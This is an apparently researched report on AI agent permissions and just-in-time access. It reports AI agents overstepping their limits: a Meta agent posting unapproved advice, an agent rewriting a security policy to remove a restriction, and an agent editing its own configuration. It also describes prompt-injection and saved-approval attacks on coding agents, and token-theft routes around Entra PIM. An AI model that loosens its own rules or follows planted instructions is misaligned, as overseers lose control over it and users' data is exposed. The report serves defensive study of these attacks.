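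### Asking, approving and changing the rule

Suppose the shop from the earlier examples uses an agent to prepare its accounts. Under the shop's rules, the agent may open the payroll folder only with the manager's approval. On Monday the agent asks to open the folder. The request alone gives it no access, but the manager approves access until 17:00 that day.

Suppose an agent needs a manager's approval each time it opens a payroll folder. If the agent can edit that rule, it can remove the approval requirement. It can then open the folder at any time until someone notices the edit and reverses it. The manager also stops receiving requests, which were the usual sign that the agent was using payroll data.

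Real products don't always keep these acts apart. Claude Code's "Yes, and don't ask again" is both an approval and a rule change.

### Two hours of open data at Meta

The Information's *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert* drew on Meta's internal messages and an incident report. After an employee posted a technical question on an internal forum, a software engineer used an in-house agent to analyse it. The agent posted its answer on the forum without the engineer's approval.

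The employee who had asked the question followed the advice, according to Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission*. For nearly two hours, engineers could open systems holding company and user data that they were not authorised to see. Meta rated the incident Sev 1, its second-highest severity level, according to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*.

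Meta confirmed the incident and said that "no user data was mishandled". It also said that the data had not left the company, according to *Meta AI agent exposes sensitive data in internal leak* (Knowles, 2026). Nobody has reported that an employee exploited the access. Engadget attributes the claim that there is no evidence of exploitation to an unnamed source, while The Decoder attributes it to Meta's spokesperson, so it is unclear whether the company made this claim on the record.

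Much of the other commentary is inference. Gidi Cohen, who runs the security company Bonfy.AI, told Knowles that neither the engineer nor the agent had a lasting notion of who should see the data, and that controls like those Bonfy.AI sells would have prevented or reduced the exposure. Cohen may be right, but he had little to base this on, because Meta has not said publicly what the advice was or which permission changed, and its internal report mentioned other contributing problems without specifying them.

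Some summaries also differ from the original report. OECD's *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident*, an AI-generated entry in a public list of incidents, identifies the tool as OpenClaw, a widely used personal agent, whereas The Information had described an in-house tool similar to OpenClaw. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1471* is more carefully worded, with "reportedly" and "allegedly" throughout.

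Meta answered the criticism by saying that a person could have made the same mistake. This is fair with respect to the exposure. An employee, not the agent, used their own permissions to change access after reading a post labeled as AI-written. A confident wrong answer from a colleague could have had the same result.

The reply is less convincing about the post itself. The engineer had asked for an analysis, and the agent published one. If the agent had needed approval to post, the engineer could have caught the error before the post went up.

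The exposure apparently had no expiry time, unlike the tokens in earlier cases. It lasted until Meta closed it, so its duration depended on how soon someone noticed.

### The policy that blocked the task

At Meta, a person was an intermediary between the agent and the access rules. George Kurtz, chief executive of the security company CrowdStrike, described a case with no such intermediary in his RSA Conference talk *The Crash Test is Over* on 24 March 2026.

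According to VentureBeat (2026), an agent working for the chief executive of a Fortune 50 company lacked the permissions it needed to fix a problem, so it rewrote the company's security policy to remove the restriction. The agent passed every identity check because its credentials were valid. The company found the change by accident.

If this account is accurate, the agent lacked permission to make the fix but had permission to edit the policy that prevented it. The restriction therefore protected very little. The intruder in Agavriloae's attack on AWS could also change the rules that restricted its access.

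The evidence for Kurtz's case is thin. Kurtz did not name the company, and CrowdStrike sells software that monitors agents. SiliconANGLE's *AI agents are about to overtake cybersecurity* (2026) gives a different version, in which a company gave its security policy to an agent that promptly rewrote it to get around the guardrails. Neither outlet reports which restriction the agent removed or how long it was gone. The case is more useful as an illustration than as a measure of how often this happens.

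Kurtz's second case, also at an unnamed Fortune 50 company, involved about 100 agents working together in Slack, a workplace chat service. According to VentureBeat, one agent posted about a defect it had found in some code, and another changed the code without human approval. The team discovered this afterwards. Nothing in that account suggests that an agent altered a rule. The failure was in the approval, because a message from one agent was enough to start another. Agents can also pass on access itself. OpenAI reports that agents in an internal evaluation in July 2026 shared exposed credentials with one another.

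### Coding agents that can edit their own settings

Better evidence comes from coding agents, whose makers have published the flaws they fixed. A coding agent mainly edits files, and its permissions are often stored in a file. If the agent can edit that file, it can turn off the requirement to ask its user before acting.

An attacker can use prompt injection to exploit an agent's ability to change access rules. This means hiding instructions in material the agent will read, such as a comment in someone else's code. If the agent follows them, it changes the rules using the access its user gave it for ordinary work, so the attacker doesn't need to edit the settings file directly or steal a password.

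GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* describes how Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant, could change settings in Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, and act under them before the user could undo the change. The editor showed buttons to keep or undo each of Copilot's changes, but only after saving the change to disk, and some settings took effect as soon as the file changed. Two outside researchers, Johann Rehberger and Markus Vervier, separately reported the same underlying problem.

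Microsoft disclosed and patched a flaw of this kind in Copilot in August 2025. MITRE's *CVE-2025-53773*, the entry in the public catalogue of software flaws, rates its severity at 7.8 out of 10 and states that an attacker could run code on the user's computer. Wiz's *CVE-2025-53773* attributes the flaw to Copilot's ability to edit a project's settings file without approval.

The editor's next release added a broader protection. According to Visual Studio Code's *August 2025 (version 1.104)* (2025), the agent now has to ask before it edits sensitive files. By default, these include common system folders, files outside the project and "dotfiles", whose names begin with a dot and which often hold settings. The user can therefore stop an edit to these files before it happens.

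The protection works only if the editor recognises a sensitive file every time the agent tries to edit one. Two later flaws show that such checks can fail. In November 2025, Microsoft (2025) fixed a way to bypass a security feature in Copilot's chat extension. OSV's *CVE-2026-45482* (2026), published in June 2026 with a severity of 8.4, records another bypass in Copilot and the editor, which occurred because the software failed to keep a file path within its intended folder. Neither record identifies the files at risk, so these flaws may not have exposed permission settings.

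Users can also weaken the protection themselves. Visual Studio Code's developers found that people were turning on automatic approval for every action "without thinking deeply enough about the consequences". Some wrongly thought they needed this setting to approve terminal commands automatically. The September release added a prominent warning and renamed the setting without carrying over earlier choices, so users who updated lost their blanket approval and had to turn it on again if they still wanted it.

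A company can keep the rules somewhere the agent cannot write, so that it doesn't have to rely on file checks and user decisions. GitHub (2026) announced in July that companies could deliver Copilot's settings through device management, the software employers use to control staff computers. For computers without device management, it also offered a settings file, which gives similar protection only if the agent's user account cannot edit it. AWS's service control policies work on the same principle.

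An agent can change its own settings without an attacker's involvement. *How My AI Agent Hacked Its Own Permissions* describes an agent that updated a developer's CV from their social media posts. The agent had permission to handle files in the project but not to change its own configuration. When the developer asked it to make the weekly job run without prompting them, the normal route failed, so the agent edited its configuration by combining file commands it was allowed to use. This is one person's anecdote. The developer had asked for fewer prompts but had not approved this method, and each command had seemed harmless when they allowed it.

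### When a reply also edits the policy

A permission prompt can be another way to change the rules. Suppose the shop's IT contractor has forbidden the accounts agent to upload files, and the manager has forbidden it to delete any. The agent then asks to run a calculation. The reply should only decide whether it may run the calculation, but some products also let the reply change the stored policy.

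*When Answering Is Administering* (2026) found that a reply to one prompt could delete restrictions set by the operator (the organisation that runs the agent) and widen the vendor's sandbox (the closed-off area in which the agent works). Whoever answers a prompt can therefore change the policy. This is particularly risky when an add-on program answers for the user, as Claude Code allows, because the user may have installed it only to save clicks.

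The remedy depends on whether the product records who wrote each restriction. If it does not, it cannot check whether the person answering a prompt has the right to lift a restriction, so it has to refuse any change that would allow something now forbidden. The shop's manager could not use a prompt to lift even their own ban on deleting files. A product that keeps this record could let the manager lift that ban but not the contractor's ban on uploads.

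*When Answering Is Administering* compared ten agent systems and found that these limits predicted which designs preserved the operator's restrictions. A single check that enforced the limits blocked the attack in Claude Code and affected the permission updates of only two existing plugins in its marketplace.

### Which acts an agent can hold

Requesting access is the safest of the three acts to leave to an agent because a person can refuse, but requests can still be misleading. *From Approval to Abuse* (2026) examines whether text planted in a code repository can lead an agent to ask for a broad, reusable permission during an ordinary task. The user may not realise that a stranger influenced a request from a familiar tool. A request that gives the exact file or command and an end time is easier to judge than one for "shell access".

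Approval is harder to delegate because an agent that approves its own requests provides no independent check. But a separate program can approve routine requests within limits that a person has set. Some approval is already delegated. In March 2026, Anthropic introduced an auto mode for Claude Code, which SiliconANGLE described as allowing it "to choose its own permissions". A mistaken approval does limited damage if it covers a single action and the agent cannot change the limits. In Kurtz's Slack case, requiring a person to approve code changes would have stopped the second agent, however persuasive the first agent's message was.

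An agent should not be able to loosen the rules that govern it. If it can, it can remove any other limit that blocks its task. The Copilot flaw and the CV agent are enough to show this, even without Kurtz's story. The agent can still draft a change and explain why it needs it, and a person can then apply it. Software outside the model has to enforce this restriction, because the agent's promise to wait is not enough.

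An agent has a stronger case for tightening a rule without approval than for loosening one. If it spots an intruder, it could reasonably block an account at once, since waiting for a manager would give the intruder more time. It might block the wrong account and stop legitimate work, but a person can reverse that, whereas nobody can take back data that a stranger has copied. Only a person should have the power to restore access.

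An agent can gain power even when the access rules are protected and its written permissions stay the same. Surapani and colleagues point out that it can install a package or a browser extension that lets it do things nobody considered when they approved the agent. This is another time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, because the agent now acting is more capable than the one someone approved.

One proposed remedy is to tie the agent's credentials to a fingerprint of its configuration, including its model, instructions, tools and memory. Any change to the configuration would cancel the credentials and require a new approval. This would detect a new extension, but an agent's memory may change at every step, and changing a single character completely changes an ordinary fingerprint, so the agent could lose access every few seconds. Another proposal is to require approval only after a significant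 change in what the agent can do. This would interrupt the agent less often, but someone has to decide what counts as significant.

### Whether human review is too slow

Agents work too fast for people to check each action. VentureBeat (2026) describes an agent that makes 500 requests to other software in three seconds. At ten seconds per request, a person would need about 83 minutes to review them. GitHub lets its agent read files without asking because it considers it tedious to approve every use of a tool.

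By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had manually set up a rule allowing shell commands, according to Anthropic figures cited in *From Approval to Abuse*. A person who has to approve hundreds of harmless commands may stop reading them, so more approval prompts do not necessarily improve safety.

But the objection is much weaker for rule changes. An agent may take thousands of actions under one set of rules, and few tasks should require it to loosen them. Software can check the individual actions. In the system Matt Caulfield of the network company Cisco described to VentureBeat, a gateway between the agent and a company's other software confirms who the user is, checks that the agent has permission, and then decides whether to allow the specific action. People would need to review only changes to the gateway's rules. Those changes can usually wait, and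 a ten-minute delay to one task is acceptable if it keeps a restriction that protects every later task.

An agent repairing a failed payment system at 03:00 might need access that its rules don't allow, and each minute of waiting would cost money. The company could approve a limited, short-lived emergency permission in advance, with an alert to the person on call. The agent could then use the permission without being able to change the rules.

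Human review may not catch the mistake. At Meta, a person made the change that exposed the data, and a second reviewer who saw only the technical instruction might have approved it too. Reviewers need to see the effect of a change, for example that it would let 4,000 more employees read customer records. Software can often calculate this before the change takes effect.

A time limit could help with mistakes that get through. Network engineers sometimes change a router's settings in a mode that restores the old ones after a few minutes unless someone confirms the change. A ten-minute limit would have cut an exposure like Meta's from nearly two hours to ten minutes if nobody had confirmed the change. The employee who followed the agent's advice might well have confirmed it, because the advice may have appeared to work. Confirmation would therefore have to come from whoever was responsible for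 the data.

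## Old approvals reused in new tasks: an experiment on coding agents

A coding agent can gain more permission than its user intended without ever editing a rule, because the approvals it saves may cover actions the user never thought about. In September 2026, Zhang and colleagues measured how quickly these saved approvals build up and how much they help an attacker.

After 64 ordinary tasks, old approvals raised the success rate of one kind of attack from zero to as much as 35%, depending on the AI model. They made no difference for one of the six models tested.

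### What an agent saves

When a coding agent asks to run a command, the user sees the whole command and usually knows which task it belongs to. The rule saved from an approval keeps only part of that information. Zhang and colleagues read the source code of eight coding agents to find out what the rule keeps, then checked their reading by saving an approval and repeating the action with one detail changed at a time.

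Four of the eight coding agents (OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI, Goose and OpenCode) save rules that allow later actions without a prompt. For example, a user might approve `python3 runner.py`, which runs a Python program, and choose to make the approval last.

| Agent | What it saves | What then runs without a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | The exact command | `python3 runner.py`, in the same project |
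| Codex | The opening words, here `python3 runner.py` | That command with anything added at the end, in any project |
| Gemini CLI | The program's name, `python3` | Any command that starts with `python3` |
| Goose | The name of the tool, `shell` | Any terminal command |

Goose has by far the broadest rule. After the user approves a request to run one program, Goose can then delete files or send them elsewhere without asking. Gemini CLI can also allow more than the user expects. If the user approves `chmod 644 note.txt`, which changes who may read and edit one file, Gemini CLI saves a rule for `chmod` that lets the agent change the permissions of other files.

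Codex's rules are usually narrower, but their breadth depends on how many of a command's opening words Codex saves. In one example the rule is just `python3`, which covers as much as Gemini CLI's. Codex keeps the rules for all projects in one file and does not record which task or project each rule came from, so a user who reads the file months later may not be able to tell why a rule is there.

A saved rule can also loosen Codex's sandbox. In a test by Zhang and colleagues, the sandbox stopped a command from writing a file outside the project. When a saved rule matched the command, Codex selected a mode in which the same write succeeded. The researchers tested these steps separately, so they did not demonstrate a complete attack on Codex. They reported the issue to the vendor before publishing.

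### How harmless tasks help an attacker

An attacker who wants an agent to do something harmful can first work out which step would make the agent ask its user for approval. The attacker then looks for an ordinary task in which the user would have a good reason to approve a similar step. The attacker may be able to get the user to do such a task, or the user may do one anyway.

The user has approved a sensible request and the agent has saved the rule as designed, so nothing malicious has happened yet. Later, an attacker plants instructions in something the agent reads, or changes a file that an approved command uses. The agent then finds a matching rule and acts without asking the user.

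Zhang and colleagues carried this out in Goose with a task that required the agent to run a supplied script. On the first run, the script was clean, and a program standing in for the user chose "always allow". Goose saved that rule for `shell`. The researchers then added a line to the script that created a harmless marker file, and ran the task again with and without the saved rule. Without it, Goose asked for approval, the stand-in refused, and no marker appeared. With it, Goose ran the altered script without asking, and the marker appeared. All five repetitions had the same result.

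The rewritten `npm test` script in the earlier Claude Code example poses the same problem. Here, the researchers reproduced it in a working product.

### How quickly approvals build up

Zhang and colleagues used tasks from Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line jobs for testing agents, to estimate how much permission accumulates in normal use. They collected the approvals from up to 64 tasks, then took actions from outside those tasks that a new user would have to approve and counted how many the saved rules let through.

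For Goose, the figure was 100% after one task. For Gemini CLI, it was 12% after one task, 44% after two and 84% after 64. It grew much more slowly for Codex and OpenCode, reaching 12% and 11% after 64 tasks.

Codex and OpenCode came out surprisingly close, given that Codex's rules are broader on paper. But the share also depends on how often later tasks repeat earlier commands. Within a project, Codex's extra breadth matters only when a command begins like an approved one and then differs from it, and few commands in this set of tasks can have done that.

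These percentages also measure convenience, because users don't have to answer a prompt when an action runs silently. After 64 tasks, Gemini CLI users avoid 84 of every 100 prompts, while Codex users avoid only 12. A Codex user who carefully approves commands one by one still answers almost as many prompts as on the first day, which makes it tempting to turn off approvals altogether.

Expiry times would limit Gemini CLI much more than Goose. If Goose deleted its rules every night, the first lasting approval of a terminal command the next morning would restore all the access. If Gemini CLI deleted its rules after every task, the share would stay at around 12% instead of climbing to 84%. A short lifetime therefore helps only if each approval is narrow enough that one task doesn't give access to everything.

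### Attacks on six models

The researchers next tested whether the extra permission helps an attacker. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent works with simulated bank, Slack, travel and office accounts. Some of the material it reads contains prompt injections, such as an instruction to send money to a stranger. They ran 508 of these cases on each of six models.

Zhang and colleagues ran this experiment on a layer of software they wrote to sit between the model and its tools, not on the coding agents themselves. The layer applied a rule as broad as Goose's, so approval for one bank transfer covered every later transfer. Each case included a series of harmless earlier tasks. The researchers fixed the series before the attack and didn't check whether its approvals would be useful to the attacker, so any useful approvals were there by chance.

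The layer blocked every harmful action when there were no earlier tasks. When there were, an attack succeeded if the model attempted the harmful action, a saved rule allowed it and the action achieved the attacker's aim. The table gives the share of cases that passed each step for GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025.

| Earlier tasks | Model attempts the action | Attempts that run without a prompt | Silent actions that achieve the aim | Attacks that succeed |
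|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.368 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.393 | 0.173 | 0.780 | 0.053 |
| 8 | 0.399 | 0.670 | 0.655 | 0.175 |
| 64 | 0.408 | 0.995 | 0.687 | 0.279 |

The success rate is the product of the rates for the three steps. After 64 tasks, it is 0.408 × 0.995 × 0.687 = 0.279. In 508 cases, there were roughly 207 attempts, of which about 206 ran without a prompt and about 142 achieved the attacker's aim.

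Almost all of the increase came from the permission layer. If GPT-4.1 had attempted the harmful action only as often as it did with no history, the success rate after 64 tasks would still have been about 25%. This makes sense because the model's input doesn't include the saved rules, which affect it only when the layer blocks an action or lets it run.

The success rate after 64 tasks was 35.1% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 23.7% for Alibaba's Qwen3-14B and 11.4% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. It was 0.4% for Meta's Llama 3.3, because that model attempted the harmful action in only about 3% of cases.

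No attack on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded at any history length. At each length, Claude attempted the harmful action in only one of 508 cases. With 16 or more earlier tasks, the saved rules allowed that attempt, but it didn't achieve the attacker's aim. Claude was safe here because it hardly ever followed the hidden instructions. The permission layer protected Claude no better than it protected GPT-4.1, so it would have done little to stop an attack if Claude had followed the instructions.

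Several of the six models are older or smaller than those a developer would probably choose for a coding agent in late 2026, and DeepSeek V4 Pro ran with its reasoning switched off. The 35% figure is therefore weak evidence about the strongest current models. Age alone doesn't explain the differences between the models, though, since Llama 3.3 is the oldest and had the second-lowest success rate.

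Old approvals may also match later attacks less well outside the experiment, because the harmless tasks and the attacks came from the same benchmark and used the same small set of tools. Someone whose work varies more from day to day might approve fewer actions that an attacker could reuse.

### Narrower rules and what they cost

Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with the same 64 earlier tasks but different rules. A medium-width rule allowed an operation only within the same general area, such as emails to any address at a company the user had already approved. A narrow rule required the same recipient, file or account. The table shows how often attacks succeeded on the four models that old approvals clearly affected.

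| What an old approval covers | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Qwen3-14B | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same operation on anything | 27.9% | 35.1% | 23.7% | 11.4% |
| The same operation in the same area | 8.8% | 11.6% | 9.6% | 1.6% |
| The same operation on the same item | 2.9% | 2.6% | 3.9% | 1.2% |
| Only what a policy written for the current task allows | 0.4% | 0.9% | 0% | 0.8% |
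| Nothing outside the current task | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Narrow rules removed most of the risk, but a few attacks still succeeded. Suppose the shop's manager lets an agent email order forms to one supplier and tells it not to ask again. A month later, the agent reads an invoice containing a hidden instruction to send that supplier the shop's customer list. The operation and the address match the old approval, so the agent can send the list without asking.

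Rules tied to the current task prevent this, because reading an invoice doesn't require sending a customer list. The fourth row comes from Progent, a system where a model reads the user's request and writes a policy that allows only what the task seems to need. The last row uses the central idea of another system, PAuth, which ties each permission to the task that justifies it.

The zeros in the last row are weaker evidence for the rule than they appear. In every AgentDojo case, the harmful action lies outside the user's task, so a rule that allows only the task's own actions is bound to block it. The list of allowed actions also came from the benchmark, whereas a real system would have to infer it from the user's request, as Progent does, and could get it wrong.

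If agents needed new approval for every sensitive action in each task, users would have to approve the same things again. After 64 tasks, a Gemini CLI user would go from answering 16 prompts per 100 sensitive actions to answering 100, about six times as many. A Codex user would go from 88 to 100 and might hardly notice. An agent that runs overnight on a schedule would have no user available to approve its actions.

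More prompts also bring back the risk that users stop reading them. Meta's executives raised this risk when the company launched Muse, its personal AI agent, in September 2026, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Muse lets users limit a permission to one task or a period of time, but lower-risk actions they have already authorised can go ahead without another prompt.

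### Attacks on three real agents

In the last experiment, Zhang and colleagues tested Codex, Gemini CLI and Goose, each with its own approval system. They changed something the command relied on but kept the user's request and the tested part of the command the same. They prepared 55 cases from Terminal-Bench tasks and ran each one five times with saved approvals and five times without. They chose the cases before running any agent, which makes it less likely that they kept only the ones that worked.

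| What the researchers changed | Cases |
|---|---|
| The program that a command starts | 21 |
| A software package that a script loads | 20 |
| The project's configuration | 10 |
| The contents of a script | 2 |
| The project folder that a command refers to | 2 |

Saved approvals raised the attack success rate by an average of 24.9 percentage points, with the three agents weighted equally, but the effect differed widely between agents. Goose, which had the broadest rules, became more vulnerable to four of the five kinds of change, and Gemini CLI to three. The increases for Codex were small.

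Changing a script's contents had the largest effect, raising the success rate by 30 percentage points for Codex, 60 for Gemini CLI and 90 for Goose. These figures are imprecise because they come from only two cases, and the increases amount to three, six and nine extra successes in ten runs. The pattern is still plausible because the command itself stays the same, as in the `npm test` example.

Unlike in AgentDojo, the researchers deliberately gave each agent an approval that fitted the attack. The 24.9 points therefore measure what an attacker can do once the right approval exists, not how often users have one. In Goose, almost any user who has chosen "always allow" for a terminal command will have one. It would be much less common in Codex, since approvals from 64 ordinary tasks covered only 12% of later actions.

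These attacks also depend much less on the model misbehaving. The AgentDojo attacks needed a model to follow a stranger's instructions, which Claude Sonnet 5 almost never did. Here the agent only had to run a command that its user's task required. A model that ignores every hidden instruction could still run an altered test script, unless it inspected the script first and detected the danger.

For the same reason, tying permissions to the task would not necessarily have stopped these attacks. Running the script was part of the task, so a rule that allowed the task's commands would also have allowed the altered script.

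### Whether asking again would have helped

Both experiments assume that a new approval prompt stops the attack. In AgentDojo, the software layer withheld every action that lacked approval, and in the Goose example the stand-in for the user refused the request. The increases therefore measure the protection lost when the user would have refused every time, although real users sometimes approve such requests.

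An approval prompt would give an attentive user a fair chance of stopping the AgentDojo attacks. For example, someone who had asked for a summary of their bills would have good reason to refuse a request to send money to an unknown account.

A prompt would help much less in the attacks on real agents. The user would see the same `python3 runner.py` they had approved before, for a task that needed it, and most people would probably approve it again. The change is inside the script, which the prompt doesn't show. In these cases, an ordinary second prompt would probably save much less than 24.9 points.

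Zhang and colleagues propose saving the details an approval depended on, such as the contents of the script, and checking them each time the agent uses the rule. If something important has changed, the agent would ask again and show the user the change. This addresses the problem better than making approvals expire sooner, because an attacker could alter a script five minutes after the approval.

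The hard part is choosing which changes matter, as it is when credentials are tied to a fingerprint of an agent's configuration. Scripts in an active project change several times a day, and packages update in the background. The researchers leave open which details an agent needs to check.

### Related flaws in Gemini CLI, Codex and Muse

Zhang and colleagues cite three published flaws as examples of permission that lasted beyond the context it was given in. According to the original reports, the flaws in Gemini CLI and Codex were slightly different, because the software trusted a project without the user's approval.

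GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026) describes two problems in Gemini CLI, with a severity of 10 out of 10. When the agent ran unattended, for example in a build job, it automatically trusted its working folder and loaded settings from it, so a stranger could run commands by submitting code with malicious settings. In `--yolo` mode, the agent also ignored detailed limits on which commands it could use, so a rule that allowed only `echo`, which prints text, allowed any command. Google fixed both problems in version 0.39.1.

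Mill and Vanunu (2025), in *CVE-2025-61260*, found that a project could make Codex load the project's own configuration file and run the commands listed in it, without asking first, as soon as a developer started the agent there. Codex trusted the file because of its location and did not check its contents, so an attacker could replace a harmless entry with a malicious one after other developers had reviewed it. This resembles the altered scripts in the experiment, although no user had saved an approval.

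The researchers, at the security company Check Point, reported the flaw on 7 August 2025, and OpenAI fixed it 13 days later in version 0.23.0. GitLab Advisory Database's *CVE-2025-61260* (2026) lists 0.23.0 as affected. That is probably wrong, because Mill and Vanunu tested that version and found that the fix worked, but using a later version avoids the uncertainty.

The Muse flaw is a better example because the attacker used access that the owner had deliberately granted. The Hacker News' *One Hidden Meta Muse Setting Could Let Attackers Turn the AI Assistant* (2026) describes how the security researcher Patrick Wardle took control of the agent through its Mac app. A program already running on the Mac could change a hidden setting so that Muse sent the user's dictation and account token to the attacker instead of to Meta.

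With that token, Wardle could read the account's chat history and give Muse orders, including on an iPhone signed in to the same account. He had the phone report its location and scan for nearby Bluetooth devices. In his tests, Muse drafted messages but did not send them on its own.

Meta removed the setting from the app within a day, according to *Meta patched Muse's zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility* (Columbus, 2026). David Singleton, a Meta executive, stressed that the attack was not a remote exploit, since the attacker first had to run code on the Mac. That is correct, but Wardle pointed out that a remote attacker could trick the user into pasting in a single command.

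The attack did not break into Meta's cloud, where a separate store holds the credentials for users' connected services. Meta designed Muse so that even the agent never sees those credentials, which stops a thief from copying them out of the agent. But someone who can give the agent orders may not need them. Removing the setting closed the route Wardle had found, though it would not by itself cancel a token an attacker had already taken.

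## Just-in-time access: what it shortens and what it leaves

Saved approvals pile up in coding agents because they don't expire. Just-in-time access avoids this by setting an end time for each powerful permission when it is granted. Companies use it mainly for administrators, whose accounts can reset passwords, read other people's files and switch off security rules.

An administrator with standing privilege has elevated powers even overnight and on holiday, so anyone who phishes the account gets them at once. If the administrator has to activate those powers first, a thief will usually find an account with only ordinary permissions. Microsoft says limiting access also reduces accidents by authorised people. How much protection just-in-time access gives depends on what the thief stole and what the role can change.

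### How an administrator gets a role for an hour

Microsoft's Privileged Identity Management (PIM), part of Entra ID, separates being eligible for a role from being active in it. Suppose the shop makes Alice, who looks after its computers, eligible for the User Administrator role. She can't reset anyone's password yet. When a colleague gets locked out, she opens PIM, picks the role, chooses how long she needs it and enters a reason.

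According to Microsoft, the shop can limit each activation to a maximum of between 1 and 24 hours. It can also require a second proof of identity and a support ticket number, although PIM doesn't check the number against the ticket system. If the shop also requires approval, PIM emails the approvers. Microsoft gives them 24 hours to respond. If they don't, Alice has to submit a new request.

Once someone approves the request, PIM activates Alice's role within seconds. It deactivates the role within seconds when the time runs out or when she gives it up early. Microsoft doesn't allow her to give it up in the first five minutes. She stays eligible for the role, so she can go through the same steps next week.

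### Two hours out of 168

If Alice holds the role for two hours a week, she has it for 2 of 168 hours, or about 1.2% of the time, compared with 100% under standing privilege. The risk would fall by the same factor, 84, if a thief tried the account once at a random moment and then gave up.

A stolen token can remain valid after the theft. Suppose a thief copies one of Alice's access tokens at a random time in the week, and the token lasts an hour. It will be valid during her two-hour active period if the theft happens during that period or in the hour before it. The chance is therefore 3 in 168, and it grows with the lifetime of the stolen credential.

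| What the thief copies | Lifetime | Chance that it is valid while Alice is active |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary access token | 1 hour | 3 in 168, or 1.8% |
| Long-lived access token | 28 hours | 30 in 168, or 17.9% |
| Refresh token | A week or more | 100% |

The calculation assumes that a token issued before Alice activates the role gains the role's powers afterwards. usd HeroLab's March 2026 advisory *Entra ID* shows this happening with an access token but doesn't discuss 28-hour tokens, so the second row is less certain. The third row matters most. Compass Security's *Common Entra ID Security Assessment Findings Part 3* (2026) notes that a stolen refresh token can last up to 90 days if a company doesn't limit sessions, and that the thief can keep renewing it.

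Activations also tend to last longer than the work. Compass Security finds maximums above four hours in many companies, and users often leave the setting as it is. If the shop's maximum were eight hours and Alice didn't shorten it, two hours of work would leave six hours of residual authority. For everyday roles, such as service desk roles, Compass Security suggests a maximum of 10 to 12 hours. Someone who activates such a role for ten hours a day, five days a week, holds it about 30% of the time.

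### Waiting for the role, or switching it on

In one of Compass Security's attack examples, a thief has stolen a refresh token from Alice's Teams app, where she signed in with only a password. PIM requires a second proof of identity to activate her role, so the thief waits for Alice to pass the check and activate it herself. The thief then exchanges the refresh token for a new access token, which carries the role's powers, and uses it to reset another user's password. PIM checked Alice's identity when she activated the role but did nothing to the other sessions under her account.

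In usd HeroLab's example, the attacker has only Alice's username and password. The company applies strict sign-in rules to active administrators, but Alice hasn't activated her role yet, so the attacker can sign in without meeting those rules and get an access token. Once she activates her role, the attacker can use the same token to create user accounts. usd HeroLab reported the problem in December 2025, and Microsoft replied in January that the system was "working as designed". The advisory recommends applying the strict rules to a group of users instead, so that they cover eligible administrators at all times.

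Requiring approval doesn't prevent either attack, because Alice's request is genuine and the approver has good reason to grant it. Approval does help against thieves who try to activate the role themselves. In Compass Security's other example, the thief has phished a session in which Alice had already given her second proof of identity. PIM's built-in check accepts that proof, so the thief can activate her Conditional Access Administrator role for five hours. The role controls the company's sign-in rules, and the thief turns off the rule that requires a second proof from every user.

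A company can instead configure PIM to require a fresh sign-in for each activation. Compass Security considers this much stronger but found a gap. Entra ID doesn't require another sign-in within five minutes of the last one, so a thief who uses a newly issued token within that time can still activate the role. In Compass Security's tests, an extra rule that blocked unapproved networks or devices closed the gap.

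Compass Security also believes that requiring a fresh sign-in would have prevented the waiting attack, which seems doubtful. Microsoft says the requirement applies only to activating the role, which then works from other sessions and devices. Microsoft suggests a second rule for anyone who signs in with the role active. This should stop the thief from getting new tokens, but in usd HeroLab's example, neither rule blocks an access token issued before the activation.

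### Approval by a program

Microsoft now has a preview feature that lets a customer's own program decide on role activations, so that approvers don't have to handle routine requests. EntraDiff's *Preview PIM role-activation extensions and dynamic-membership incident samples* (2026), an AI-generated log of documentation changes, dates the feature's instructions to the week of 8 June.

Microsoft's *Configure custom extensions for Privileged Identity Management role activation (Preview)* describes how a program can screen requests to activate a role. Privileged Identity Management (PIM) sends the program the request before any approver sees it. The program can deny the request, let it continue to a human approver, or return `AutoApproved`, which makes PIM activate the role without human approval. Microsoft gives the example of skipping the approver when the requester is the engineer on call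 during a serious incident.

A program can be stricter than a busy approver. It can confirm that a ticket number exists, which PIM doesn't do by itself, or refuse someone who hasn't passed a security screening. But the role is only as safe as the systems the program consults. If the rule approves any on-call engineer during a serious incident, an attacker who has stolen an on-call engineer's session may only need to open an incident ticket. The organization could make this harder by accepting only tickets that someone else opened.

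### What remains after the role ends

PIM removes an expired role within seconds, but an application may have stored a record that the user had it. Microsoft warns that the user may then keep their access, depending on how the application works. Signing out and back in can help with some applications, but an attacker has no reason to do this.

Changes made during the activation also outlast it, like the permanent key that a thief can create with a short-lived token. The attackers in these examples reset a password, created an account and turned off a sign-in rule, and each change would have lasted until someone found and reversed it.

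The sign-in rule is particularly serious because PIM relies on such rules. When a company requires a fresh sign-in for activation, a Conditional Access Administrator can edit or remove that requirement. PIM falls back to demanding a second proof of identity if the rule doesn't exist, but according to Microsoft, it doesn't do so if someone has turned the rule off. A thief who held the administrator role for a few minutes could therefore make more powerful roles easier to activate. Microsoft advises companies to treat everyone who can edit these rules as highly privileged.

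### Evidence that it reduces harm

Neither Microsoft's documentation nor Compass Security's findings measure whether companies that adopt PIM suffer fewer break-ins or smaller losses. Microsoft sells PIM, and Compass Security, which tests customers' systems, reports that it sees the same weak settings "frequently" but doesn't say how many companies it assessed. The argument for just-in-time access therefore rests mostly on reasoning about exposure and on vendors' and testers' experience.

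That reasoning is sound for a thief who arrives at the wrong time with a short-lived token. The benefit could be smaller than expected from the hours alone, because Compass Security has seen companies use PIM as a reason to skip other protections. A study would have to account for this and for the likelihood that companies that set PIM up carefully are more careful in other ways.

### Tying a token to a key

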